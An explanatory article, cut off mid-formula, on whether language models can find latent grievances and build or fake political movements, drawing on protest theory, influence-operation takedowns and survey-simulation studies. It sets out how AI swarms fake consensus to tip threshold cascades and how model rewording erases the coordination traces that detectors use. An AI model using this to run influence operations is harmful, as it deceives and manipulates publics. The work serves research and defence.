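# Can language models design political movements around latent grievances?

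## What the question asks

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn to read and write prose from vast amounts of text. Many kinds of political actors now use them to write and plan, some openly and some from behind fake accounts. The question here is whether a language model could find discontent that a population has not yet organized around, and plan a campaign that turns it into a political movement, real or faked. Nobody has tested all of this in one study. Researchers and companies have tested or observed parts of it, and people often cite a result about one part as if it settled another.

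### Terms

Suppose a town cancels its last evening bus. Shift workers who now pay for a taxi home have a *grievance*, a complaint against one's circumstances or those in power. The encyclopedia chapter *Social Movements* (Giugni and Grasso, 2020) gives falling purchasing power and a lack of political representation as typical examples. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) also counts moral outrage over a violated value as a grievance.

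A *latent grievance* is one that many people hold but nobody has voiced in public or organized around. The bus riders have a latent grievance as long as each of them grumbles at home and sees the lost service as private bad luck. Latency comes in degrees. For example, people can complain in a private chat group for months before any journalist or councillor hears of it.

Tilly's (2004) *Social Movements, 1768-2004* defines a movement as the combination of a sustained campaign of claims on some authority, a repertoire of actions such as meetings, marches and petitions, and public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A riders' association that petitions about the bus, packs council meetings, wears matching badges and keeps at it for a year would qualify as a small movement, but a single petition would not. Other scholars emphasize ties between people. Mario Diani, whose definition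 Giugni and Grasso quote, calls a movement a network of informal interactions among people or groups who share a collective identity and a conflict. A hashtag with a million posts does not by itself meet either definition.

*Mobilization* means getting people to act together for a cause, for example by donating, signing petitions, voting or protesting. Persuading thirty riders to come to Tuesday's council meeting would be one example.

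*Astroturfing* is organized activity disguised as spontaneous action by ordinary citizens. If a taxi firm paid strangers to sit in the council chamber and pose as residents pleased with the cut, that would be astroturfing. Something very similar happened in New Orleans, where dozens of people in orange T-shirts came to public meetings to support a $210 million gas plant proposed by the power company Entergy. The Lens' *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign* (2018) reported that they had received $60 to attend or $200 to deliver a prewritten speech, and that some were professional actors. Entergy said it had hired a PR firm to bring supporters but had not known that anyone would pay them. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the company later agreed to a $5 million penalty in a proposed settlement that would let it continue building the plant.

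An *influence operation* is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example in which somebody creates a hundred accounts that look like those of ordinary citizens and has all of them push the same political view for a week. This is also astroturfing, but some influence operations involve no fake crowd, such as planting a forged document on a website.

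### Five abilities

Turning a latent grievance into a movement takes at least five abilities, and a model could have some of them without the others.

**Finding a grievance** means naming a complaint that people already hold but have not yet organized around. A model that reports anger about rents after a summer of rent protests has not done this. To succeed, it would have to make a dated prediction, specific about who is aggrieved and why, that a later survey or protest confirms. It would also have to be right more often than a local reporter or an ordinary poll. Hit rates matter because guessing is easy. As van Stekelenburg and Klandermans put it, "grievances abound while protest does not", and a long enough list of plausible complaints will always include a few that lead to protest.

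The next step is **framing**. People can dislike a situation for years without blaming anyone for it. A frame names who is responsible, what would put things right and why it is worth acting. Giugni and Grasso write that mobilization requires a critical mass of people to see the situation as unjust and immoral, not simply as unhappy or tolerable. The frame also has to fit what those people already believe. Sociologists call this fit frame alignment, a term from *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986), which draws on fieldwork in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighborhood movements. A model succeeds at framing if people with the grievance adopt its frame as their own more readily than they adopt an experienced organizer's.

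**Planning a campaign** means choosing the demand, target, allies and order of steps. Polish is weak evidence that a plan is good, because language models write polished documents about anything. Tilly describes a movement as an interaction among claimants, the authorities they address and a watching public, so a plan has to hold up when the authorities respond. For example, the council might restore the bus on three nights a week, and half the riders would be satisfied and leave the campaign. A plan succeeds if the group can carry it out with the people and money it has, if the model revises it sensibly when opponents respond, and if it takes the group further than the group's own plan would have. This last gain is called *uplift*, which is how much more an actor achieves with a model than with the tools it would otherwise use.

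**Getting people to act** is the easiest ability to measure. Researchers can count signatures, donations or protesters and compare them with what similar people did without the model's appeal. Stated intentions are a poor substitute. *Individuals in Action*, a later book by van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, describes two Dutch campaigns against cruise missiles with about the same share of sympathizers. The vast majority of people who meant to sign a petition did so, but more than half of those who meant to join a street demonstration stayed away. A model's success at raising petition signatures may therefore not carry over to actions that take more effort.

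**Keeping people organized** distinguishes a movement from a single good turnout. *Individuals in Action* sorts participation by how long it lasts and how much it demands. Committee work is open-ended and demanding, and the few who do it usually know that everyone else benefits without helping. Success would mean that members still turn up, recruit others and settle their quarrels many months later. The theory is also least helpful on this point. In 2013 van Stekelenburg and Klandermans listed the "paradox of persistent participation" among the things their field still had to explain.

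### What the model does and what people do

The statement that AI can build political movements has at least three meanings, and they need different evidence.

The question may mean only whether a model can help people run a campaign. They choose the cause and the message, and the model writes, translates or sorts. One operator in Kenya, whose account Anthropic removed, had Claude produce batches of 50 posts, many praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The political message was set before Claude wrote any posts.

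A stronger claim is that a model plans a campaign, proposing the grievance, the frame and the steps, and people carry it out. The closest case in the same report involves three Iranian state-aligned accounts whose users had Claude build campaign plans and doctrine manuals. But those users worked for propaganda institutions whose purposes were already set.

The strongest claim is that a model starts and runs a campaign on its own, without a person choosing the cause. An AI swarm, a group of AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate toward one goal, could in principle work this way, but a person can also start one. Even a largely automated campaign can have a person choosing its cause. An operator in Bangladesh built software that produced invented news in fixed batches with little supervision, but the operator had chosen the party to favor and the audience to reach. People started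 all nine influence operations that Anthropic describes. This is only weak evidence that models never start one, because the company selected notable cases from those it had detected and was looking for human customers who misused its product.

Evidence for the modest claim is not enough to support the others. For example, a model that can write fifty convincing posts about electricity prices may still be unable to identify which complaint is worth campaigning on.

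### Amplified, faked and real

Some campaigns amplify disputes that are already public. In a chapter of Jackson and Smith's *What It Takes to Investigate Influence Operations* (2022), the investigator Ben Nimmo gives the example of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran fake accounts. In October 2019 it used Instagram to put memes in front of supporters of Black Lives Matter, LGBTQ rights, gun rights and conservatism. The agency did not have to discover these disputes because they were already long-running and prominent.

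Faking support takes even less discovery, since no grievance need exist. The aim is *synthetic consensus*, a false appearance of wide agreement among accounts that seem independent. Central direction tends to leave traces. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) studied campaigns that Twitter had exposed and found that, on average, 74% of the accounts in each had posted or reposted the same message as another account within a short time. Ordinary users rarely did so, and a German vaccination campaign that the researchers judged to be genuine looked much like ordinary use. They attributed the copying to shirking by hired workers, who reuse text to avoid writing new posts. Language models make rewording a message almost effortless, so this trace may fade.

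Starting a movement that real people join is the only one of these activities that requires somebody to find a latent grievance. Such a movement can still have a paying sponsor. In *Grassroots for Hire*, Walker studied the consultants whom corporations and some advocacy groups hire to organize public participation, and the people these consultants recruit may be sincere. He also found that unethical astroturf strategies are often ineffective. A rough test is what would remain if the sponsor left. An amplified dispute would continue less prominently, and a faked crowd would disappear. A movement with real members might survive, because they have the grievance whether or not anyone funds the campaign. Some cases are mixed, such as when real residents join a campaign that began with invented ones.

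### The Breakout Scale

Investigators most often measure how far an influence operation has spread with the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo first published in 2020. Its six categories are based on how many platforms carry the operation's content and how many communities see it there. A community is a self-defined group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper.

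| Category | How far the operation got | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost only one another |
| 2 | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums and usually drew no real engagement |
| 3 | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the content on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, once influencers in several countries picked up its posts in late 2020 |
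| 4 | Uncritical reporting in mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Amplification by a celebrity or leading politician | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, presenting leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted |
| 6 | A direct effect, or a credible risk of one, in the real world or in lawmaking, policy or diplomacy | The storming of the US Congress on January 6, 2021 |

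Long operations move between categories. Secondary Infektion was in Category Two for nearly all of its run but jumped once to Category Five, so Nimmo advises rating single moments and treating a long campaign as a sequence of them.

He is also careful to call the result *potential* impact. The scale helps investigators decide quickly which operation to deal with first, on the principle that content nobody sees cannot influence anybody. It does not measure whether people change their minds, how many turn out, or whether they come back. Real-world action appears only in Category Six, where a mob in the Capitol gets the same score as a diplomatic protest, such as when Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by an influence operation.

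A high rating can even reflect who owns the station that broadcasts an operation's material. Anthropic put a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four because a local radio station broadcast its material daily and local news outlets carried it. According to an outside investigation that Anthropic cites, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had created and funded that station.

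The scale has a more specific weakness when applied to latent grievances. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but fits badly when an operation doesn't need wide exposure, such as when an operator builds relationships and settles into a community. Patient organizing looks a lot like that. Someone who spent six months winning the trust of one closed group of bus riders would stay in Category One until the day the riders blocked the depot.

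EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares other frameworks and finds that they discuss impact under different names, including "effect" and "effectiveness". SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) probably sets the strictest standard. It accepts only a change in behavior, measured against what would probably have happened without the intervention. Very little evidence about real campaigns meets that standard.

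### Which evidence bears on which ability

Theories of protest are relevant to all five abilities because they indicate which conditions a campaign has to meet. Studies that compare a model's reading of public text with surveys or later events help show whether it can find grievances. Experiments on people can test framing and getting people to act, usually over a short period and for acts that take little effort. Simulated social networks can test planning, but only with a simulated public. Takedown reports and outside investigations document planning and faked support in real campaigns, and sometimes how many people those campaigns reached, but they seldom measure what anyone did in response. Parties and public consultations that use models openly come closest to showing whether a model helps people stay organized, but mostly for groups that people had already decided to form.

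## What theories of protest predict

Most societies have many more complaints than movements, and scholars have competing theories about what is usually missing when a complaint doesn't lead to a movement. If it is a good argument or a workable plan, language models could start movements that would otherwise never have formed, because they can produce both with little effort. If it is money or trust, language models would change much less.

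### Discontent, free riding and resources

One possible explanation for the absence of protest is that people are not discontented enough. Ted Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970) is the best-known version of this idea. It attributes unrest to *relative deprivation*, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. For example, a town that never had an evening bus may be calmer than a richer town that has just lost one. In Gurr's account, unrest requires intense, shared discontent, which is scarce and which nobody can create just by writing about it. The ability to generate text easily would therefore matter much less than the ability to find grievances, because anyone who could see the gap widening would know where to expect unrest.

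Evidence for a close link between deprivation and protest turned out to be weak. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, cite several studies that found little or no relationship between how deprived people were, or felt, and whether they protested. They add that Gurr himself, in his later research, emphasized how dissident groups were organized more than he had before.

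Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) had already suggested why discontented people might do nothing. Movements usually seek *collective goods*, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to obtain them. If the council restores the evening bus, a rider who skipped every meeting can still board it. One more person at a meeting hardly changes the odds of success, so a self-interested rider leaves the work to others, and if every rider reasons this way, the campaign never starts. Olson thought that large groups overcome this "free riding" mainly through coercion or rewards that only contributors receive. If he is right, the scarce abilities are getting people to act and keeping them organized. A model can make the easiest contributions even easier, for example by drafting a rider's letter to the council, but the rider still has to give up an evening to attend a meeting.

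McCarthy and Zald took up Olson's problem and concluded that the study of movements should begin with money, labor and organization. They were willing to assume that any society always has enough discontent to supply a movement, if the movement is well organized and backed by the resources of an established elite group. They went further "for some purposes", writing that "issue entrepreneurs" and organizations may define, create and manipulate grievances. This is the classic literature's boldest statement of the idea that someone could design a movement, and people who worry about language models could easily cite it. But McCarthy and Zald offer it as an assumption supported by some cases that were recent when they wrote, and their main case supports only part of it.

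That case is the campaign for Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, organized older people into groups only after the legislation had reached Congress and the American Medical Association had said that the elderly were not complaining about their care. Although the organizing came from above, McCarthy and Zald say that the elderly no doubt needed money for medical care. The unions had therefore organized people around something close to a latent grievance.

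Resource mobilization theory gives a language model more to do than any other classic theory of protest. If discontent is plentiful, finding it achieves little, and the scarce skills are planning and keeping people organized. A model can do much of the writing, research and scheduling that a lobbying group pays its staff to do, but it can't supply the money or the standing with Congress that the AFL-CIO has. McCarthy and Zald drew mostly on left-wing American organizations, and later sociologists have kept only some of their ideas. Pamela Oliver's course notes, *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, describe some of the article's many hypotheses as "clearly wrong" and others as "quite useful".

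### Framing, trust and hidden opinions

Resources do not explain why people come to see a misfortune as somebody's fault. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, review the research on this question, much of which grew out of their own work in the 1980s. Even deciding whom to blame can go wrong in ways outsiders can't easily see. Dutch farmers in one survey blamed the European Union for their situation but directed their anger at the Dutch government, so a campaign against the EU would have targeted the institution they blamed but drawn on little of their anger.

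Framing is the scarce ability here, and cheap text should help with it. A model can draft fifty frames in the time an organizer takes to draft one. Benford and Snow even have a term close to latent grievance, an "unmobilized sentiment pool", which a movement reaches by linking its own frame to what those people already believe. But they argue that a frame's success depends partly on things outside the text:

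- **Who says it.** American peace groups in the 1980s had former members of the defense establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll, speak at their rallies because audiences found them more credible on nuclear weapons.
- **Whether the speakers live up to it.** Ordinary Chinese citizens joined the student protests of 1989 partly because the students' behavior in Tiananmen Square matched their words, while the state's policies did not match its claims.
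- **What the audience has lived through.** Feminist frames did poorly among Czech women in the 1990s, many of whom associated women's employment with exhaustion and with the communist state that had imposed it.

More forceful writing can even backfire. Activists in the nuclear disarmament movement who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to doubt that they could do anything about it. The theory is also more useful for explaining why a frame worked than for choosing among fifty drafts, because the research mostly covers successes. Benford and Snow single out the Czech research as one of the few studies of a frame that failed, and they introduce many of their propositions with the word "hypothetically".

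Doug McAdam studied why some people who agreed with the American civil rights movement went on to take serious risks for it. In the summer of 1964, more than 1,000 volunteers, mostly white students from Northern colleges, went to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach. Within ten days local segregationists had murdered three participants, according to Publishers Weekly's review of McAdam's *Freedom Summer*, and dozens more later suffered beatings and arrests. McAdam compared the volunteers who went with applicants who withdrew before the summer began. Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went tended to have more experience of activism, belong to more organizations and have closer ties to other volunteers. He concluded that conviction makes people willing to take part in high-risk activism, while friends and organizations help ensure that they follow through.

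In McAdam's account, the scarce abilities are getting people to act when they have something to lose and keeping them organized. Both depend on relationships that take years to build, and easily produced text adds little to them. The finding matters less for low-risk acts such as signing a petition, which people will do without a friend taking part.

Timur Kuran's theory leaves the most room for deception. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this *preference falsification*. A government can then look unshakeable while most of its subjects privately want it gone. If a trivial event slightly increases the opposition's "apparent size", the government's support can collapse. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argues that Eastern Europe's revolutions of 1989 surprised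 leaders, participants and observers because East Europeans had concealed their opinions from one another as well as from the state.

The theory implies an obstacle for language models and a possible way around it. A model that looks for grievances in public text will do worst where people hide their opinions, which is where the largest latent grievances may be. But if people join a movement because it looks large, someone who can easily fake its size may not need to know much about the grievance.

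### One hundred people in a square

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, uses simple arithmetic to show how much collective action can depend on how many people appear to be taking part. He gives each person a *threshold*, the share of the group they must see acting before they join in. His running example is a riot, where joining becomes safer as more people take part because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. He means the model to apply equally to strikes, voting and other choices that depend on how many people have already made them.

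Suppose 100 people are standing in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. The chain continues until all 100 have joined.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet participation falls from 100 people to one. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

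The general rule is short. Let *F(x)* be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r(t)* be the share who have joined by time *t*. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

If 60% of the crowd has joined, everyone with a threshold of 60% or below will take part in the next round. Participation stops growing at a level *r* where *F(r) = r*, with *F(r)* being the share of people whose threshold is *r* or below, because everyone willing to join at that level has already joined.

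A crowd with exactly one person at each threshold is artificial, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve. He kept the average at 25 and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation increases toward about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 just past that point. Below the critical spread, too few people have low thresholds to bring in the next ones. Slightly above it, there are just enough for the riot to reach the middle of the curve, where so many people have similar thresholds that each new rioter brings in several more.

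This is why even near-perfect knowledge of average discontent may not be enough to predict a movement. A survey that measured the average threshold to the nearest whole number could give the same result for a crowd that produces six rioters and one that produces 100. Real surveys measure thresholds less well, because they record how people feel, and a threshold also depends on what people stand to lose. A shift worker who is furious about the bus but afraid of her employer may have a higher threshold than a mildly annoyed pensioner.

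Chance and friendship add to the difficulty. If a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0% to 99%, and random groups of 100 gather, then in about half of the gatherings either no one riots or one person starts and no one follows, even though the city's mix of thresholds is the same every time. Friendship can also change individual decisions. In Granovetter's example, a person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100, so she would stay out if she counted everyone equally. But if she has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend twice, she perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

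Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, showed that the model is less fragile in large groups than it looks. They simulated the bell-curve crowd again but let people occasionally join too early, hold back or drop out, with an average error rate of 3%. Under Granovetter's strict rule, a quarter of their crowds of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With the errors, the crowds converged on full participation, usually within 25 rounds, because eventually someone joined early and triggered others to join when the crowd would otherwise have stalled. Groups of 1,000 got there within 10 rounds, while groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before.

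Average discontent may therefore be more useful for forecasting protest in a large population than Granovetter's square suggests. But the simulated people all responded to the participation of the whole group. Workers on different shifts at different companies are more like many small groups, each mostly unaware of the others, and Macy and Evtushenko found that prediction remains hard in small groups. A good local organizer may know that one particular driver will come if two of his colleagues do, which no amount of public text would reveal. A fair test of a language model's forecasts also needs many predictions, because a correctly identified grievance can fail to produce a protest when one person in the chain is missing.

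### Faking the count

Thresholds depend on what people see, which an AI swarm could change. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, makes the most prominent case that this is a danger. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate toward shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

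They argue that a swarm creates synthetic consensus by planting the same view in many separate communities, in the language of each, and having its accounts like one another's posts. Members of each community see what appear to be independent people agreeing. Because people tend to adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, some adopt the view and repeat it. The damage goes beyond one false belief, because a crowd's combined judgment is better than an expert's only when its members judge independently. A related essay by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, argues that fabricated accounts can make a fringe view look like the opinion of a majority.

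In Granovetter's second crowd, one person is rioting and everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. A single convincing fake rioter would be enough to set off the rest. The two people with a threshold of 2 would join, bringing the visible total to four, and the chain would continue until all 100 real people had joined. The fake would not have persuaded anybody that the cause was just, and whoever planted it would have needed no special insight into the crowd's grievance. If the lowest threshold among those waiting were 40, the same fake would achieve nothing. Faked support is therefore most powerful where many people are already willing to act and each is waiting for the others, as Kuran thinks they were in Eastern Europe before 1989.

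Schroeder and colleagues mention mobilization only briefly. They write that swarms "may tip norms into action", possibly from the edges of social networks, where they say early mobilization often begins. They call their pathways to harm "conditional claims", and their evidence is mostly about individual capabilities and tactics. Language models can write falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than falsehoods written by people, and conversations with them have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network has copied articles across hundreds of domains that few people read, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

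Schroeder and colleagues project a combination of capabilities in which one operator runs thousands of personas that stay active in communities for long periods, run millions of small experiments and gradually change what members believe. They describe no real case in which a swarm that met their definition convinced a community that a view had majority support when it did not. The clearest measurement they cite predates generative AI and shows a weak effect. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no change in opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits of cost and speed it worked under. The second point is a plausible reason to expect a larger effect, but it does not replace a measurement of one.

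Marcus and colleagues give more examples of real operations. In July 2024 the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted an AI-assisted, Russia-linked operation with 968 accounts on X that impersonated Americans. A company called Doublespeed, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, advertises a way to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". These examples are good evidence that people build and sell such tools, but they don't show how many real people changed their minds or joined anything.

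### Would people believe the count?

Joining a riot becomes safer as the crowd grows, because each member is less likely to be arrested, but invented supporters do not add to this protection. If 4,000 accounts promise to come to a banned demonstration and 40 people turn up, the police can arrest all 40, and their friends will hear about it. Swarms also cannot easily supply the close ties that McAdam found among the volunteers who went to Mississippi. Schroeder and colleagues would answer that accounts with lasting identities can earn trust over months, which may be true of online friendships. Still, the riskier an act is, the more people need things from one another that an account cannot give. These limits matter much less for online petitions and hashtags, where an invented name counts as much as a real one unless somebody checks. Street protest is not entirely out of reach either, since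 Russian operatives got some Americans to attend real rallies in 2016.

A movement's opponents already answer its frames with their own, and they could run swarms too. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the two sides would cancel out, because outrage and fear spread more easily online than civil argument and because well-meaning groups will not impersonate people. Their argument is fair where one side is well-meaning, but it does not cover unscrupulous rivals, such as parties that both invent supporters. It also leaves out governments, which may gain the most from a faked majority. In Kuran's theory people stay silent because they think they are alone, so a government could keep a grievance latent by flooding social media with fake contented citizens. Synthetic consensus may be better at preventing movements than at starting them, because people can stay silent without taking a risk.

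Exposure can ruin a cause, and people who sincerely joined it have the most to lose. Benford and Snow's point about consistency suggests why. A campaign that claims to speak for ordinary people contradicts its own frame if it is caught inventing them. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome exposure, since discovered fakes spread as much confusion as a successful deception. This holds for a foreign state that wants Americans to distrust one another. But anyone who wants a lasting movement needs its members to trust it, so the risk of exposure deters them.

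Suspicion may also weaken the method. Suppose a woman will sign a petition once she sees 30 other signatures. If she comes to believe that half of all online signatures are fake, she will wait for 60. If everyone reasons this way, swarms will lose much of their power unless they grow. Genuine campaigns will also need 60 signatures, but they can't fake the extra 30. Schroeder and colleagues expect some users to retreat into private groups and others to rely on follower counts, verification badges and fame. A union or a celebrity could still win trust that way, but a few dozen shift workers with a real complaint and no reputation might not.

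As one remedy, they discuss letting people prove that they are human without revealing who they are, so that visible support is again evidence of support from real people. They call stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder. They also warn that millions of people online have no identification, that operators can hijack verified accounts, and that real-name rules would endanger dissidents who need anonymity to speak safely.

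## Studies of whether models can read grievances from text

Suppose an organizer in the town that lost its evening bus asks a language model to help find a cause. The model could summarize what residents have complained about online, estimate how many residents share each complaint, or infer a complaint that nobody has voiced. The tasks get harder in that order, and so does checking the answers. People can check a summary by reading the same posts. Checking an estimate requires a survey that also reaches residents who never post. Nobody can confirm an inferred complaint until a later survey covers it or a vote or protest reveals it. Finding a latent grievance is the third task, and there is the least evidence about how well models do it.

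### Summarizing what people have said

Before language models, researchers often searched for grievances with word lists. The Grievance Dictionary, a tool for assessing threats of violence, scores text on 22 themes, such as desperation, threat and grievance, by counting weighted terms. The method is fast but ignores context, so "We condemn these threats" scores for threat, while "They took everything from me. Tomorrow, they will answer for it" may score nothing.

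Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, tested whether software that uses context does better. They took sentences in five languages from about 169,000 public Facebook posts, on subjects ranging from political protests and bushfires to Taylor Swift's tour. At least two native speakers rated each sentence. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even native speakers disagreed about a fair number of sentences.

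Each system then ranked the sentences by how likely they were to express a theme. Tian and Rizoiu scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 when every true example ranks above every false one. On randomly chosen sentences, the dictionary scored 0.21. Qwen3, an open-weight language model from China, scored 0.25 with instructions alone and 0.31 after extra training. A smaller classifier that read the whole post reached 0.36, and one trained on human ratings reached 0.40. Reading the whole post helped most with quoted speech, meaning spread over several sentences, and grievances that the writer only implied.

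All of these scores are far from perfect, although the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. The themes also fit politics poorly because they come from research on people who might turn violent. A high score may reflect one man's feud with his employer as easily as a town's anger about buses.

In *Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media*, Pera and Aiello (2025) studied something closer to mobilization, which was how near Reddit commenters were to acting. They sorted comments by whether the writer named a problem or solution, urged others to act, intended to act, or reported having acted. Crowdworkers labeled comments from 42 communities concerned with activism and rights. Of the 369 comments that passed quality checks, 202 named a problem or solution, 44 urged action, 14 expressed an intention to act, and nine reported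 taking part. Pera and Aiello had used keywords to pick comments likely to be about collective action, so reports of action are probably even rarer in ordinary conversation.

The best language model in Pera and Aiello's test, a version of Meta's Llama 3, scored 0.71 out of 1 at separating any kind of participation from none and 0.52 at identifying the level. Identifying the level is difficult partly because the levels are hard for people to tell apart too. When Pera and Aiello both labeled the same 80 comments, their agreement was 0.69. In climate discussions, the classifiers found plenty of participation in communities that keyword methods would not have recognized as activist, which is a more useful finding for an organizer.

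Accuracy at this level may be good enough for a summary, since a model that mislabels a quarter of the comments can still produce a decent list of the ten most common complaints if its mistakes don't all favor the same one. Public bodies could use such lists. *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models of its era on posts in English, Sepedi and Setswana, to help South African government departments notice problems in their areas. Some parties, such as Japan's Team Mirai, openly use models to handle suggestions from the public. In all these cases, the models work from complaints that people have already written down.

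### Why counting posts misleads

A good summary of posts can still give a very wrong idea of what a population thinks. Imagine a town of 10,000 people in which 5% post about local affairs. Of those 500 posters, 60% are angry about the bus. Among the 9,500 who never post, 20% are. A model that read every post without a single error would report that 60% of the town is angry. The true share is

*0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.03 + 0.19 = 0.22*

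or 22%. This is *selection bias*: the people who appear in the data differ from those who don't, in the very respect that somebody wants to measure. Collecting more posts would not help, because the model has already read them all. Weighting the posters by age or income would help only if silent people of the same age and income felt the same way, and people often post because they are angry.

Posts can also understate anger. If criticizing the council were risky, perhaps only 10% of posters would complain while 40% of the silent residents were angry. An estimate based on the posts would then be 10%, when the true share of angry residents was 38.5%. Kuran calls hiding one's views in this way preference falsification. Even in the first town, 1,900 of the 2,200 angry residents never post.

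Tian and Rizoiu found selection bias in an earlier test set. Half of its sentences were chosen because the dictionary had given them high scores, and raters found at least one of the 22 themes in 46% of those. In the new random sample, raters found at least one in 12.9% of sentences. The comparison is rough because the earlier raters saw each sentence without the surrounding post. Still, a campaign that searched for angry words and then measured the anger in the results would make the same mistake.

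### Simulated survey respondents

If most people never post, a model could answer survey questions for them. A *simulated survey respondent* is a language model instructed to answer a survey question as a particular kind of person would, such as a 60-year-old nurse in Ohio. Researchers can run thousands of these and count the answers, or ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. They then compare the result with a survey of real people.

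*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea of using language models to simulate survey respondents. The study gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, short biographies based on real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and had it predict how each person voted for president. Its predictions matched the participants' answers for 85% of people in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020, even though its training text ended in 2019. The biographies included each person's party and ideology, which made the task easier. For 2020, GPT-3 correctly predicted the votes of 97% of strong partisans but only 53% of independents, little better than chance. Independents may be the people that organizers of a new movement most want to understand.

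*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center. When not told to answer as anyone in particular, most models differed from the general public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. They poorly reflected the views of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly. Without such instructions, one model tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

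*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a later, larger test, combined 20 datasets and evaluated 45 models. A score of 100 means that a model predicted the real distribution of answers exactly, and 0 means that it did no better than giving every option an equal share. If 80% of people say yes and 20% say no, an equal guess is off by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 62% yes is off by 18, which is 40% less error, so it scores about 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

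*SimBench* found several kinds of error that would hinder a search for hidden discontent. Training models to follow instructions made them better at predicting answers to questions where people mostly agree, but worse where opinion is widely spread. Models also predicted what people say in surveys better than what they choose in gambles and moral dilemmas. On conspiracy beliefs, which give rise to some movements, even the leading models often did worse than assigning every answer the same probability, perhaps because developers train them to avoid such views.

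Training models on survey data reduces their error in predicting answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on more than 3,000 Pew questions and tested them on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and real answers along the answer scale. Treating every answer as equally likely gave an error of 0.208. The largest Llama 3 model they used had an error of 0.160 before training and 0.096 after. A second sample of real people would have had an error of 0.033, so training closed about half the gap between the model and that sample.

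### How many people is a model worth?

By late 2026 much stronger models were available. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and expressed their accuracy as a number of real people. The average squared error of a random poll is *V/n*, where *n* is the number of people in the poll and *V* measures how divided they are. If a model's average squared error is *G*, the model is worth

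*r = V/G*

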